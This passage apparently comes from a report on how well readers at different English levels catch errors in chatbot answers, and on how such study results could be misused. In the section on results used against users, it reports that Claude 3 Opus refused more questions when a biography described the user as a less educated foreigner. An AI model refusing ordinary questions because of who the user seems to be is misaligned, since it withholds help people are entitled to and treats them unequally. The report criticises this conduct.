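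Paying the participants would be fairly cheap. With 68 people at each of four levels in both mirrored groups, a study needs 544 participants. Paying them £15 an hour for three hours each would cost about £24,500. Pairing English with each of 41 other languages would cost about £1 million. Experts to write and check the answers may well cost more, but a large developer can afford both. A small company that builds an app on someone else's model probably can't, but it could use the developer's results if its app works similarly.

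Finding participants for small languages is a harder problem than funding. Researchers studying Papiamentu would struggle to find English speakers who have learned it to B1, so there might be no mirrored group. Many Papiamentu speakers went to school in Dutch and may read it more easily than Papiamentu. Researchers can still compare the same people in Papiamentu, Dutch and English, which requires fewer participants. They can also combine data from several languages in one statistical model, though this pulls the estimate for a small language towards the average and could hide an unusually bad result. If only 20 people are available, publishing a result with a wide margin of error is better than leaving the language out.

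Simulated users cost little and are available in any language the model can write. In the tests with simulated learner English, however, the simulation damaged the questions as well as weakening the English. Simulating readers raises a different problem. A model playing a B1 reader probably has the information that ibuprofen is risky with warfarin, so it has to simulate missing the error, and how often it does so depends on its built-in assumptions about B1 readers. Such simulations can help researchers find badly written questions before a study. They could replace people only if researchers had first shown that they match human results, which cannot be checked in languages without human data.

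### When results are used against users

A company that learns that B1 readers miss more errors might stop giving them medical answers. Claude 3 Opus has already behaved somewhat similarly, refusing more questions when a biography described the user as a less educated foreigner.

In the signal detection example, out of 1,000 answers, group A accepts 40 wrong ones and 736 correct ones. If the chatbot refused to answer, the group would avoid the 40 errors but lose the 736 correct answers. Refusing may be the right choice for questions about drug doses, but for most questions it isn't. The choice also depends on what people would do instead. Someone who can call a pharmacist loses little, while someone who would ask a cousin or guess may end up worse off.

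Publishing the results by group could also encourage employers or officials to treat people with weaker English as gullible. Researchers can reduce this risk by naming the product and the reading level, as in "At B1, readers missed 50% of the errors in this product's English answers." A statement like "immigrants believe false answers" blames people for a problem that a better product might solve. Researchers should also avoid publishing results for groups so small that others could identify the participants.

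Developers can use the findings without guessing anyone's proficiency from their spelling. They can give every user a button that shows the answer in another language next to the original, with a link to a source in that language. The man in Leeds could then read the ibuprofen sentence in Portuguese and compare it with a Brazilian medical page.
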